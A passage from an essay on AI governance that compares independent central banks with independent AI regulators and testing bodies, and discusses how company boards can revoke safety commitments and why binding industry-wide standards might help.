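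Defenders can reply that the legislature can always change the law, though in the United States this may take a two-thirds majority to overcome a president's veto. Tucker has a better reply for central banks. A president who could print money could spend it without asking Congress for taxes, so an independent central bank protects the legislature's power. There is no equally clear argument of this kind for having an independent regulator license AI models. A president who can block any company's model gains a lot of power, as the export controls on Anthropic suggested, but strict legal limits might prevent abuse without an independent regulator.

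Downey accepts that there are good reasons to keep the Fed independent of the president, including Trump's unpredictability, but denies that these are reasons to make it independent of Congress. An AI testing body that answered to the legislature would meet much of her objection. That arrangement would help less in Britain, where the government usually controls a majority in Parliament.

The democratic objection is weakest against independent testing and publication. Voters can't judge a government's AI policy if the government decides which test results they see. Protecting the people who publish those results gives voters more control over AI policy.

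### What a company's board can undo

A legislature has to change the law to remove a central bank's independence, whereas an AI company's board can usually rewrite a safety policy at a single meeting, or let the chief executive do it. According to Rost, Anthropic did not consult governments, safety researchers or the people affected when it replaced its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

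Yet companies fit the theory of time inconsistency better than governments do. A company may sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, but once the model exists, it may be tempted to release it because a rival is about to take its customers. Fortune (2026) calls restraint by one company alone a "strategic liability".

Companies might therefore benefit from a promise they couldn't revoke, provided their competitors had to make it too. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a model in which one company develops a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, well-chosen safety standards for both companies made the product safer and better than it was without regulation. They could also leave both companies better off, because each could rely on the other to do its part. Weak rules for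 only the company adapting the system could make the product less safe. The benefits depend on strict penalties, which a company's board can't credibly impose on itself.
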